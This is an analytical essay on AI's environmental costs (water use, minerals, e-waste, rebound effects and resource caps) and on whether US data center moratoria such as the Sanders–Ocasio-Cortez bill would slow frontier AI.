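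Masley writes that he has not found any place in America where a data center's normal operation has harmed access to water. This is compatible with the evidence on peak demand, because utilities try to prevent shortages by refusing requests or building more capacity. The burden may instead appear as higher bills or less water capacity for new homes. Switching to dry cooling moves the burden to the power grid. In some places, even annual water consumption is large. Google's data centers in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, consumed about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's total, according to Anderson and Stellato.

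Google also pays for projects that restore water to rivers and aquifers, and calculates that these replenished 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78% of its freshwater consumption. A restored wetland can help a watershed, but it does not give a town larger pipes or more treated water when demand peaks in summer. A California bill pending in June 2026 would address peak demand more directly by requiring data centers to estimate their water use on the busiest day before they apply for a license.

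### The error in *Empire of AI*

*Empire of AI* also includes the claim Lohmann repeated, that a Google data center in Cerrillos would use more than 1,000 times as much water as the area's residents. Google's application to the Chilean government gave a maximum of 169 liters a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year. The municipal water agency had reported that residents used 5,097,946.72 liters in 2019. Hao divided the first figure by the second and got about 1,045.

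The agency had labeled cubic meters as liters. One cubic meter is 1,000 liters, so the residents had used about 5.1 billion liters, and the correct ratio was 1.045. The mistaken figure would have left each of the 88,000 residents with less than a fifth of a liter a day for drinking, cooking and washing. Hao had found the figure strange and asked a Chilean colleague to check it. The agency did not reply, but local journalists and organizations vouched for the figure.

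After Masley questioned the number in November 2025, Hao confirmed the mistake. Hao (2025) explained the correction the following month. In the new text, the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos."

Masley and Hao still disagree about whether to use the maximum permitted water use. Masley points out that Google was allowed to draw about the same amount in The Dalles but used only 20% of it. On that basis, the Chilean data center would have used about a fifth as much water as the residents. Hao replies that assuming any figure below the maximum would be speculation, and that companies can ask for more water later. In Aragon, Spain, Amazon sought 48% more water for its existing data centers.

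More recent numbers partly support both Masley and Hao. Google's water consumption in The Dalles in 2025 was twice the figure Masley used, and almost 40% of its permitted maximum if that limit had not changed. But Google's existing campus in Chile used only 397 million liters of drinking water in 2023, according to BNamericas' *Google starts construction of US$850mn Uruguay datacenter*. That is about 7% of the maximum for Cerrillos, though the two sites may differ in size. Hao's "could use" is accurate, but the Cerrillos data center would probably have used much less in a normal year.

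Hao also corrected the book's statement that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year worldwide by 2027. The study behind the projection gave this range for water withdrawal, most of it at power plants that return the water. Its estimate of consumption was about a tenth as large.

### Google's project in Uruguay

In Uruguay the main dispute was about secrecy and priorities. Google announced a data center near Montevideo in 2020, and the environment ministry kept its expected water use confidential. Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher, sued for the information and won in March 2023. The ministry appealed, arguing that the information was a trade secret, according to BNamericas' *Google's Uruguay datacenter plans running into water trouble*. The plan turned out to allow the data center to use up to 7.6 million liters of drinking water a day.

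That year Uruguay had its worst drought in 75 years, and salty water came out of many of Montevideo's taps. Quaiser and Mergenthaler (2025) report in *How AI boom is impacting Latin America, US* that people protested over the water and the lack of public consultation. One slogan was "It's not drought, it's pillage."

The data center could not have caused the shortage, because Google had not built it. Masley says the city's water system handles 500 million liters a day. The data center would have taken at most about 1.5% of that, and he expects it would have taken closer to 0.3%. In her book, Hao blames the crisis partly on the government for letting industry, mainly export farming, take more than 80% of the country's fresh water. Masley answers that most countries divide their water similarly. Both points leave open whether a government should promise drinking water to a new industrial customer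 without telling residents how much.

After the protests, Google replaced its plan for two data centers with a plan for one, with a third of the original capacity and air cooling that consumes no water, as BNamericas reports. The redesign shows that the water use was avoidable, though air cooling uses more electricity. The new data center could use up to 560 gigawatt-hours a year, about 5% of Uruguay's electricity demand, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Google's Neighbors* (2026). Builders had almost finished it by May 2026.

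The site still poses risks to water despite its air cooling. It will store diesel for 27 backup generators, and the Pulitzer Center found that the environmental study never assessed groundwater, although an aquifer lies 2.5 meters from the site. Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite a prediction that the data center would produce 86 tonnes of hazardous waste, with no plan for disposing of it.

### Minerals in chips, servers and backup power

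Data centers need large amounts of copper and much smaller amounts of several rarer materials.

| Material | Typical use in a data center | Largest producer |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Power cables, transformers and cooling equipment | Chile (mining) |
| Gallium | Power electronics and optical parts | China (refining) |
| Germanium | Fiber-optic cables | China (refining) |
| Tantalum | Capacitors, which steady the current on circuit boards | Democratic Republic of the Congo (mining) |
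| Rare earths | Magnets in hard drives and fans | China (mining and refining) |
| Cobalt | Some backup batteries and the wiring inside some chips | Democratic Republic of the Congo (mining) |
| Lithium | Backup batteries | Australia (mining) |

The IEA estimated in 2025 that data centers' demand in 2030 would equal about 2% of current world demand for copper, a little over 3% for rare earths and roughly a tenth for gallium. AI would account for only part of this. If AI-focused data centers took about half of the copper, in line with their expected share of data center electricity, they would use about 1% of current world demand.

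Electric cars and power grids need far more of some of these materials. Batteries, mainly for vehicles, use nearly 90% of the world's lithium. The roughly 17 million electric cars sold in 2024 contained about 50 kilograms of copper each, or around 0.9 million tonnes in total, which is 3% of world supply. Power grids used several times as much. Some of the new grid equipment will serve data centers, so the 2% estimate for copper may be slightly too low.

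Gallium is the exception, because AI could put real pressure on its supply. Refiners get it as a by-product of making aluminum, so they cannot easily produce more when only gallium is in demand, and almost all of these refiners are in China. A gallium shortage is, however, a different problem from the damage mining causes.

### Mines and chip factories

In *Extractive AI*, Hogan and Lepage-Richer argue that AI depends on mining that destroys habitats and contaminates groundwater, often in conflict zones with weak labor laws. They name cobalt, nickel, lithium and three rare earths but do not estimate how much of the damage comes from AI.

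There is good evidence that the tantalum trade helps fund a rebel group in eastern Congo. M23 seized the Rubaya tantalum mines in 2024, and United Nations experts estimated that it was collecting at least $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. But phones, cars and game consoles contain tantalum capacitors as well as servers, so an AI company would have little effect on M23's income by buying fewer servers. It might have somewhat more by insisting on traceable tantalum. Cobalt is easier to avoid, because lithium iron phosphate batteries, a common alternative for backup power, contain none.

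Chip factories rinse silicon wafers with ultrapure water because even tiny traces of minerals can ruin a circuit. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a plant that can use 37 million liters a day, or about 3.6 billion gallons a year. Han and colleagues find that factories generally consume around 20% of the water they withdraw. At that share, the plant would consume about 0.7 billion gallons a year, compared with Google's 10.9 billion. The plant might also make chips for products unrelated to AI.

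Supply chains can matter more than this example suggests. Han and colleagues cite a large technology company whose suppliers accounted for over 99% of its water footprint, but they warn that data on suppliers' water use are often incomplete.

### Electronic waste and hardware lifetimes

The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, from refrigerators to phones, and less than a quarter of it was documented as properly collected and recycled, according to the United Nations' Global E-waste Monitor. A 2024 article in *Nature Computational Science* by Wang and colleagues projected that generative AI would add 1.2 million to 5 million tonnes between 2020 and 2030. In the highest scenario, it would add about 2.5 million tonnes in 2030 alone, or 3% of the 82 million tonnes that the monitor projects for that year.

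The amount of electronic waste from AI depends heavily on how long servers last. A company that always runs 60,000 servers discards 10,000 a year if each lasts six years, but 20,000 if each lasts three. In 2025 Alphabet assumed six years in its accounts and Meta five and a half. Amazon shortened its estimate for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI. These are accounting assumptions, and a company may resell old servers or move them to less demanding work instead of scrapping them. But if newer chips make old ones unprofitable sooner, AI's waste could grow faster than the number of servers in use.

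Servers should be easier to recycle than household electronics, because a few companies own huge numbers of identical machines and know where they are. But these companies often destroy old drives to protect customers' data, which makes reuse harder.

### Who bears the damage and who is paid

Bot Populi, a website on digital justice, shares Kwet's view that AI continues a colonial pattern, and points to lithium mines on Indigenous land and the planned data center in Uruguay.

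The best evidence for ecologically unequal exchange concerns whole economies. Jason Hickel and colleagues calculated in 2022 that rich countries gained a net 12 billion tonnes of raw materials through trade with poorer ones in 2015, counting the materials used to make traded goods. Economists disagree about whether the low prices that poorer countries receive reflect exploitation or lower productivity. The calculation includes food, clothing and fuel, so it does not isolate AI's contribution.

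The theory fits parts of AI's supply chain well. Congo, one of the world's poorest countries, supplies cobalt and tantalum for equipment whose largest profits go to companies in the United States and Taiwan. But the theory fits Australia, China and Taiwan badly. Australia mines the most lithium and is rich. China suffers pollution from refining rare earths, but it can also restrict exports, which gives it great power over its customers. Taiwan earns a great deal from chips, though Bhardwaj and colleagues link the industry's demand for electricity there to blackouts that affected more than 5 million people.

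Much of the direct pressure on water falls on communities in the United States, which has more data centers than any other country. If a town in Georgia gets a poor deal from a technology company, that is inequality within a rich country.

Disposal fits the theory only in part. The E-waste Monitor estimated that uncontrolled shipments carried about 3.3 million tonnes of electronic waste from rich countries to poorer ones in 2022. Workers there may burn cables or use acid to recover metal, at great risk to their health. But these shipments were only about 5% of the world's electronic waste, and the estimate does not separate AI servers from other electronics.

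Uruguay is a harder case because the World Bank classes it as a high-income country and Google will pay for the electricity it uses. Masley sees such projects as a simple trade in which a country provides some water and gets an industry it can tax. But Data Center Dynamics reports that Google bought the land for its data center in a free trade zone, where Uruguay exempts companies from most national taxes. The data center will provide only about 50 permanent jobs. Uruguay may still gain from construction work and electricity sales, but the tax benefit is much smaller than Masley suggests.

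Unequal exchange therefore reasonably describes some of AI's supply chain, particularly the Congolese mines, but AI causes only a small part of the damage there. Even if developers stopped building AI data centers, most of the demand for copper, cobalt and tantalum would remain. This supports Kwet's case for capping all materials instead of AI alone.

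## Whether efficiency gains reduce total resource use

Kwet's cap on materials would be unnecessary if better technology reduced resource use by itself. Supporters of expansion expect AI to become more efficient and to save energy in the rest of the economy. Degrowth writers expect people and companies to offset the savings by consuming more. The degrowth case depends more on this dispute than on any figure for today's data centers, because rich countries would not have to give up growth if efficiency could improve faster than their economies grew.

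### Jevons and the rebound effect

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that better steam engines would not reduce Britain's coal use. James Watt's engine did the same work as earlier engines with much less fuel. This made steam power cheaper, so factory owners found new uses for it and burned more coal. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes Jevons as calling the belief that efficiency reduces fuel use "wholly a confusion of ideas". British coal output nearly tripled between 1865 and 1913.

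Researchers measure rebound as the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels. Suppose a driver who burns 500 gallons of fuel a year buys a car that needs only 400 for the same trips. If cheaper driving leads to longer trips and the driver burns 420, the rebound is 20%. Jevons described a rebound of more than 100%, in which total use rises, and economists call this the Jevons paradox. As Michigan Public (2025) points out, a small rebound still leaves a net saving, so evidence of rebound does not by itself show that efficiency is useless.

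Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply three kinds of rebound to AI:

- **Direct rebound:** a product becomes cheaper to use, so people use more of it.
- **Indirect rebound:** people spend the money they save on something else. A company that cuts its software costs might spend more on flights.
- **Economy-wide rebound:** efficiency changes prices and creates industries throughout the economy, as the steam engine did.

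Economy-wide rebound is the hardest kind to measure, because researchers can't observe how the economy would have developed without the invention. This kind of rebound can also help the environment. Luccioni and colleagues give the example of technology companies' long-term contracts for renewable power, which create new supply that other customers can use some of. Four companies signed almost 30% of such corporate contracts worldwide in 2020.

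### A model of direct rebound

Price elasticity of demand measures how strongly use responds to price. If a 1% fall in price raises use by about 1.5%, the elasticity, ε, is 1.5 (ignoring the minus sign). Suppose that efficiency improves by a factor of η, so each use takes 1/η as much energy, and that the price falls in the same proportion. Use then grows by a factor of η^ε, and total energy changes by

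η^ε / η = η^(ε − 1)

If efficiency doubles and the elasticity of use with respect to efficiency is 0.5, use rises by 41% but energy consumption falls by 29%. If the elasticity is 1.5, use rises by 183% and energy consumption rises by 41%. The Jevons paradox, in which efficiency gains increase total consumption, therefore requires an elasticity above 1.

This is too simple for AI because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing several leading models. Chips and staff cost far more. If energy makes up a share *s* of the price, the new price is

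1 − *s* + *s*/η

of the old one. With *s* at 5%, halving the energy per task lowers the price by only 2.5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, use would rise by about 4%, and total energy would still fall by 48%.

But this correction applies only to improvements that save just electricity, such as better cooling. Many improvements also save processor time. If a new chip costs the same as the old one, draws the same power and does twice as much work, it halves the cost of both hardware and energy for each task. The simple model is then close to right again. Better software can have the same effect. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI improved the systems that run its cheapest GPT-5.6 model and then cut the model's price by about 80%, which is more than electricity savings alone could have paid for.

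A data center that installs better cooling will almost certainly use less energy overall for the same service, but a company that makes its models cheaper to run may not reduce its total energy use.

### How demand responds to AI prices

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the elasticity of demand from daily data on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often run the same open model at different prices, so the researchers could see how usage responded to price while the model stayed the same. Their preferred estimate was about 1.1, just above the threshold for a Jevons paradox.

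Much of that response came from customers who switched suppliers. If one of two bakeries cuts the price of an identical loaf, it may sell far more bread even though the town eats hardly any more. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is well below their estimate and that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper suppliers automatically, so part of the measured response may not reflect customers' decisions.

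The long run could be different. A company might take a year to rebuild its customer service around AI, and data on daily price changes would not capture that decision. OpenAI expects its price cuts to make work such as large-scale document analysis "economical to run broadly", which is the mechanism Jevons described. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) adds a theoretical reason to expect a strong response. Cheaper tokens encourage developers to build more complex agents, which use more tokens for each job, so demand grows even if the number of jobs stays the same.

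Customers have also used efficiency gains to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly flat during 2025 because they moved to more capable models. The falling cost of a fixed task therefore greatly overstates what most customers saved.

### Why rising totals do not prove the paradox

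Energy per task has fallen quickly. Google reported that its median Gemini text prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) quotes the company as saying that one generation of its AI chips was 2.7 times as energy-efficient as the one before. Google's total electricity use nevertheless rose 37% in 2025.

The pattern holds across the industry. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models has grown. Token use must therefore have grown more than tenfold. As an example of direct rebound, Luccioni and colleagues point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI processors in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though its chips had become more efficient.

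These figures show that efficiency gains have not reduced total resource use, but they don't establish that the gains increased it. Use would have grown anyway because models became more capable, companies added them to search engines and office software, and investors paid for services that users got for free.

Total energy use alone cannot show whether efficiency gains reduced it, because that depends on how much the number of tasks would have grown without them. For example, if the number of tasks grows tenfold while the energy per task falls by 80%, total energy use doubles. Efficiency prevented a tenfold rise in energy use if the number of tasks would have grown tenfold anyway, but it caused the doubling if the number would not have grown at all. It increased energy use only if the number of tasks would otherwise have less than doubled.

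Eric Masanet and colleagues calculated in *Science* in 2020 that computing in the world's data centers grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose only about 6%. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts of runaway electricity use made during the dot-com boom turned out wrong. But some of the gain in the 2010s was a one-time result of moving work from small, wasteful server rooms to large data centers. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that hardware efficiency is also getting harder to improve as chips approach physical limits.

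A sudden price cut such as OpenAI's offers a better test than annual totals. If OpenAI published its usage before and after the cut took effect on July 30, 2026, researchers could compare it with usage of similar models whose prices did not change. They would also have to account for customers who switched from competitors. Without such data, the evidence supports a substantial direct rebound in AI but not a confident claim that it exceeds 100%.

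### How much AI could save elsewhere

AI could save far more energy in other industries than it uses. Grid operators use it to forecast wind and sunshine, which lets them keep fewer fossil-fuel plants running in reserve. Navigation apps can choose routes that burn less fuel, which reduced emissions by an average of 3.4% in a Google study that Luccioni and colleagues cite. Other systems find methane leaks in satellite images or search for new battery and solar materials. The benefits of materials research are the hardest to predict, since a compound that looks promising in a computer model may be impossible to manufacture cheaply.

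In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or around 5% of emissions from energy. This is four times what the agency now expects data centers to emit that year. But the IEA found no momentum that would ensure such adoption, and warned that the actual effect could be marginal.

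The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues reached a higher figure in *Green and intelligent*, also published in 2025. They estimated that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in just three sectors, mainly by helping cleaner products to spread faster:

| Sector | Possible annual saving by 2035 (billion tonnes) | How AI would help |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | More output from wind and solar farms |
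| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Cheaper and better-tasting substitutes |
| Cars | 0.5–0.6 | Faster adoption of cleaner vehicles |

They estimate that all data centers and AI emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, so even their lowest estimate of the savings is twice their highest estimate of the emissions. But almost all of the range in the total savings comes from meat and dairy, which people may refuse to give up however well AI designs the alternatives.

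Rebound would reduce these savings too. In 2021, Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed studies of economy-wide rebound and concluded that it may cancel more than half of the energy savings expected from efficiency improvements. If it canceled half of the IEA's figure, 700 million tonnes would remain, still twice what the agency expects data centers to emit. Replacing coal power with solar is less vulnerable to rebound because it lowers emissions even if electricity use stays the same or rises slightly.

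Comparisons between AI and human workers are a much worse guide to total resource use. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) states that language models use far less energy per task than human labor. Luccioni and colleagues cite a similar study, in which AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page than a human writer. But a writer replaced by AI still eats and heats a home, so the AI's emissions are added to the writer's unless the writer consumes less.

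### AI in oil and gas extraction

Oil companies use AI to find deposits and drill more productively. Luccioni and colleagues cite a deal in which Microsoft would help ExxonMobil produce another 50,000 barrels a day in Texas and New Mexico. A group of Microsoft employees estimated that the added emissions could be as much as 640% of the carbon Microsoft aimed to remove from the air that year. Microsoft did not include these emissions in its accounts.

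The percentage sounds enormous partly because Microsoft's removal target was small. Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the extra oil would emit

50,000 × 365 × 0.43 ≈ 7.8 million tonnes

a year. It would take about 180 deals of this size to cancel the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes of savings. Together they would produce about 9 million barrels a day, roughly 9% of the world's oil.

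The net effect of each deal is also smaller than 7.8 million tonnes, because extra oil lowers the price slightly and leads other producers to pump less. If they cut back by half as much as ExxonMobil added, net emissions would rise by about 3.9 million tonnes. And some AI projects in the industry reduce emissions by finding leaks.

Even so, the deal exposes a gap in the optimistic estimates. Stern and colleagues' three sectors do not include oil extraction, so their total leaves out one of the industries in which AI is most likely to raise emissions. AI makes many kinds of business more productive, and its effect on the climate depends partly on which businesses buy it. Luccioni and colleagues want companies to disclose when they sell AI for uses such as oil exploration, which would at least let researchers subtract the extra emissions from the savings.

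### Faster growth and decoupling

The largest rebound could come from economic growth, and even a small increase in growth could matter. If AI raised world growth by half a percentage point a year for ten years, the economy would end up about 5% larger than otherwise. If emissions rose in proportion, this would cancel the IEA's entire 5% saving. Emissions might rise less if much of the new production used clean power.

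Total energy use rises when GDP grows faster than energy use per unit of GDP falls. World energy use per unit of GDP fell by about 2% a year in the 2010s and has fallen more slowly since. In 2023 governments agreed to aim for a 4% annual fall by 2030. The table gives the change in total energy use after 20 years at different rates.

| GDP growth per year | Energy per unit of GDP falls 2% a year | Falls 4% a year | Falls 6% a year |
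|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +21% | −20% | −48% |
| 4% | +46% | −3% | −36% |
| 6% | +114% | +42% | −7% |

An economy in the first row grows by 3% a year while its energy use per unit of output falls by 2%. If AI doubled both rates, total energy use would rise by 42% over 20 years instead of 21%, even though the economy would be much more efficient. But if AI doubled the rate of efficiency gains and raised growth only to 4%, energy use would fall slightly.

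O'Neill and colleagues expect economic growth to outpace efficiency gains if AI causes the explosive growth that some researchers predict. If GDP grew 30% a year, energy use per unit of GDP would have to fall by 23% a year to keep total energy use steady. Most economists expect AI to boost growth far less, in which case it could either raise or lower total energy use.

In a 2019 model of innovation, Pueyo assumed that governments priced energy use heavily and that better technology could eventually cut energy use per unit of output by at most 80%. After 50 years, total energy use was 56% higher with 2.5% annual growth, about 20% lower with 1% growth, 50% lower with no growth, and 69% lower when the economy shrank by 1% a year. These results leave out rebound, so the growing economies would probably use more energy than these figures.

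Pueyo accepts that AI could speed up innovation so much that the model no longer held, but only until efficiency reached its physical limit. If AI delivered the whole 80% saving tomorrow, an economy growing at 2.5% a year would return to its original energy use after about 65 years. If AI also raised growth to 10%, this would take only about 17 years.

The model assumes a fixed mix of goods, which is a serious weakness because people in a richer economy might spend more on live music and less on cars. That shift would lower energy use per unit of GDP without any new technology, though nobody can know in advance how large it would be. Higher energy use also need not raise emissions if clean power grows fast enough, but the extra energy would still require land and minerals.

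### How a resource cap changes the result

Under a resource cap, a government limits how much of a resource can be used in a year and sells permits for that amount. Users must hand in a permit for each unit they use, and the government can sell fewer permits every year. O'Neill and colleagues write that caps can apply to production, such as mining, or to consumption, such as data centers' electricity use.

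In the simple model, if efficiency doubles and the elasticity is 1.5, use grows 2.83 times and energy rises by 41% without a cap. If a cap holds energy at its original level, use can only double, and the price of each use settles at 63% of the old price instead of 50%. Customers still get twice as much at a lower price per use, and the government collects the difference between 63% and 50% as permit revenue. If the elasticity is 0.5, energy use falls by 29% without a cap, so the cap has no effect unless the government lowers it below that level.

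A cap on data centers alone would stop direct rebound in the country that imposed it, but not indirect rebound. A company that saved money on AI could still spend it on flights, and data center developers could build abroad. A cap on the whole economy's energy or material use would cover both data centers and flights, but resource use could still move abroad through trade unless the government also counted the resources used to make imports.

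The European Union has capped carbon emissions from power plants and heavy industry since 2005, and by 2024 those emissions had fallen by about half. The cap and subsidies for renewable power both contributed to the decline. As long as the cap holds, a new data center that draws power from a European gas plant mainly raises the price of emission permits for everyone else instead of adding to total emissions.

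A tax works less directly. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens and accepts that it might weaken the extra demand that falling prices create. The paper suggests delaying the tax until AI begins to transform the economy, so that cheaper AI can spread first. Degrowth writers would object to this delay. Unlike an energy tax, a token tax gives companies no reason to use less energy per token. To hold energy use steady, a government would have to keep raising either tax as AI became cheaper.

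A country that caps energy use also doesn't have to settle the argument about green growth in advance. Suppose the cap falls by 2% a year. If energy use per unit of GDP falls by 5% a year, GDP can still grow by about 3% a year. If that ratio falls by 2%, GDP stays flat, and if it falls by only 1%, GDP has to shrink by about 1% a year. Supporters of green growth and degrowth could vote for the same cap while expecting different results.

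If GDP began to fall, degrowth supporters would keep the cap and redistribute income, while a government committed to growth would be under great pressure to sell more permits.

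## Whether data center moratoria would slow dangerous AI

A data center moratorium is cruder than a resource cap, but governments have been quicker to try it. It is also the one policy that both ecological critics and some safety advocates support. However, halting construction could protect a town's water supply without delaying the AI systems that safety advocates fear.

### The campaign for a national halt

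In December 2025 more than 230 organizations supported a letter asking Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers. Food & Water Watch, the American environmental group behind the letter, helped launch the Stop Data Centers Coalition the following June. By then more than 500 organizations had joined the call, including health, faith and labor groups, according to the group's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026). Food & Water Watch objects to rising electricity rates, strain on local water, climate damage and the political power of technology companies, but does not mention superintelligence.

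Campaigners differ in how much they ask for. The AI Now Institute points to three groups that want a three-year halt on tribal lands only: Honor the Earth, the Indigenous Environmental Network and a coalition against data centers on Native land. In November, Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) went further, introducing a "Limits to AI Act" meant to restrict AI's threats to both humanity and the natural world. This brings the ecological campaign's language closer to the safety movement's.

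The campaign has public support. Food & Water Watch cites surveys by the news site Heatmap in which 61% of respondents supported a nationwide moratorium and 70% opposed new data centers near their homes. The difference suggests that some people object to the location more than to the industry.

### Halts in Maine, New York and Texas

Towns and counties acted before the states did. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office counted more than 100 local moratoria by March in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). According to the Rockefeller Institute, the town board of Lysander, near Syracuse, New York, voted in May for a six-month halt at a meeting where more than 350 residents opposed a planned 300-megawatt data center.

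Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide data center moratorium. The bill would have stopped construction of large data centers until November 2027 and created a council to evaluate new proposals. AllMind's *AI struggles to model for angry Main Street mobs*, a summary of a Reuters column, gives the threshold for "large" as 20 megawatts. In April 2026, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expected Governor Janet Mills to sign the bill (*Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*), but she vetoed it.

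New York's legislature passed a one-year data center moratorium on June 4. Governor Kathy Hochul chose to act on her own instead, Hughes (2026) reports in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, and signed an executive order on July 14. For up to a year, the order pauses state environmental permits for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings. During the pause, officials will work out how to measure the centers' environmental effects, according to Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*. Lawmakers kept pressing for rules of their own, French (2026) reports in *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*. Hochul had until December to sign or veto their bill, according to Gadget Review's *New York Bans New Data Centers For One Year*, which also reported that the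 state's grid operator was reviewing 24 proposals totaling 9,000 megawatts, an average of 375 megawatts each.

Texas paused approvals of large data centers because of its grid. Developers had requested an estimated 474 gigawatts of connections, more than five times the state's record demand, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the requests on August 3, according to Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests* (2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, then held back notices it had planned to send developers on August 7, and the state's utility commission approved the delay two weeks later, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott's data center construction pause will take 'several months'*. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done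 in December* reports that ERCOT ruled out approving any large data center before the November elections.

Abbott had also told environmental regulators to stop approving data center permits. Foxhall (2026) reports in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* that the regulators resumed approvals in November, after he lost reelection. A developer that plans to generate its own power could therefore move ahead while others wait for the grid audit.

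The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it stops | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine bill | Construction above 20 megawatts | Until November 2027 | Governor vetoed it |
| New York order | State environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | Up to one year from July 2026 | In force |
| Texas grid audit | Grid approvals for large new users | Until the audit ends | Due to finish in December |
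| Texas permit pause | Environmental permits | Until regulators resumed work | Ended in November |
| Federal bill | Construction and upgrading of AI data centers | Until Congress ends it | Congress has not passed it |

The state measures apply to data centers regardless of what they compute. New York's order stops a 60-megawatt center for bank records but allows a 49-megawatt center for AI, even though Meta needed only 27 megawatts to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Training frontier models now takes far more power than that, but a rule written to protect a grid is still a poor match for the concerns of safety advocates.

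### What the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez designed their bill to slow AI itself. Their announcement calls it a "reasonable pause" in AI development that would give democracy time to catch up. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) begins with 16 findings, most of them warnings from scientists and executives. The findings include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, Amodei's prediction that it could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and the safety movement's open letters of 2023 and 2025. Only one finding concerns resources, citing a Meta data center in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans, and none mentions water or the climate.

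The conditions for lifting the halt are much broader. Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them, so that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity", among other things.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
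- Affected communities can approve or reject each data center.
- New data centers receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The moratorium has no expiry date, so it would continue for as long as Congress could not agree. But a later Congress could repeal it without meeting any of the conditions, since one Congress cannot bind the next. The list of conditions is a bargaining position, which fits Regunberg's argument that a moratorium gives its supporters leverage.

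For safety advocates, the condition on federal approval has the same gap as ordinary licensing, because it covers only products that companies release, not models they use for their own research.

The bill defines an AI data center in two ways. The first covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. A rack of ordinary servers usually draws less than 10 kilowatts, while a rack of AI processors can draw more than 100. Connected sites under common ownership count as one, so a company could not avoid the definition by splitting a campus into small buildings. But the second definition would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer used only for weather forecasting.

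Work on these centers could not "commence or proceed", so half-finished projects would have to stop too. The ban also covers upgrades to existing centers, which matters for safety because a company that could not construct new buildings could otherwise replace the processors in its old ones. If the new chips were 2.7 times as energy-efficient, as Google said of one recent generation, the same building could do 2.7 times as much computing with the same power. The bill does not define "upgrading", though, and companies would probably argue that replacing worn-out chips with newer ones was ordinary maintenance.

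The Secretary of Energy would publish a quarterly report on every AI data center, covering water, energy, emissions, noise, chemicals, jobs and finances. The secretary could inspect sites and issue subpoenas to check the information. The reports would give measurements to ecological critics, who now rely on models and partial disclosures. They would be less useful to safety advocates because they would not have to include how many processors a center has or what it is training, though its electricity use would allow a rough estimate of the number of processors.

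The bill also bans exports to any country without comparable laws of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale. Probably no country has laws that combine approval of AI products, community consent and union jobs, so the ban would apply to American allies as well as China. Its reach would depend partly on how regulators applied it to chips that Taiwanese factories make from American designs. Existing export controls cover some chips made abroad with American technology.

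### Early objections from safety advocates

When Sanders announced the plan in March 2026, before its text was available, some safety advocates argued that it would probably fail and might do harm. They expected AI companies and their investors to lobby for repeal. Existing data centers would keep running, and companies would spend their money on improving results from the computers they had. Even a full year without construction might therefore delay frontier AI by only months.

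They also asked what Sanders would do with the extra time, since pausing construction does not solve job losses or alignment. An American halt would not bind China, and they preferred a treaty banning superintelligence, enforced through data center inspections. They also worried that voters would associate AI safety with environmental complaints that these advocates considered weak, which would make other regulation harder to pass.

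The bill addresses some of this. The halt would last until Congress passes a list of laws, though writing that condition into a bill is much easier than designing an agency that can judge whether a model is safe. The export ban would make it harder for companies to move abroad and for China to buy American chips, but it would not stop China from making its own. The ban on upgrades would close one way around the halt, which is to expand computing at existing data centers. The bill's findings are mainly about catastrophe and jobs, so it relies less on environmental arguments than its critics expected.

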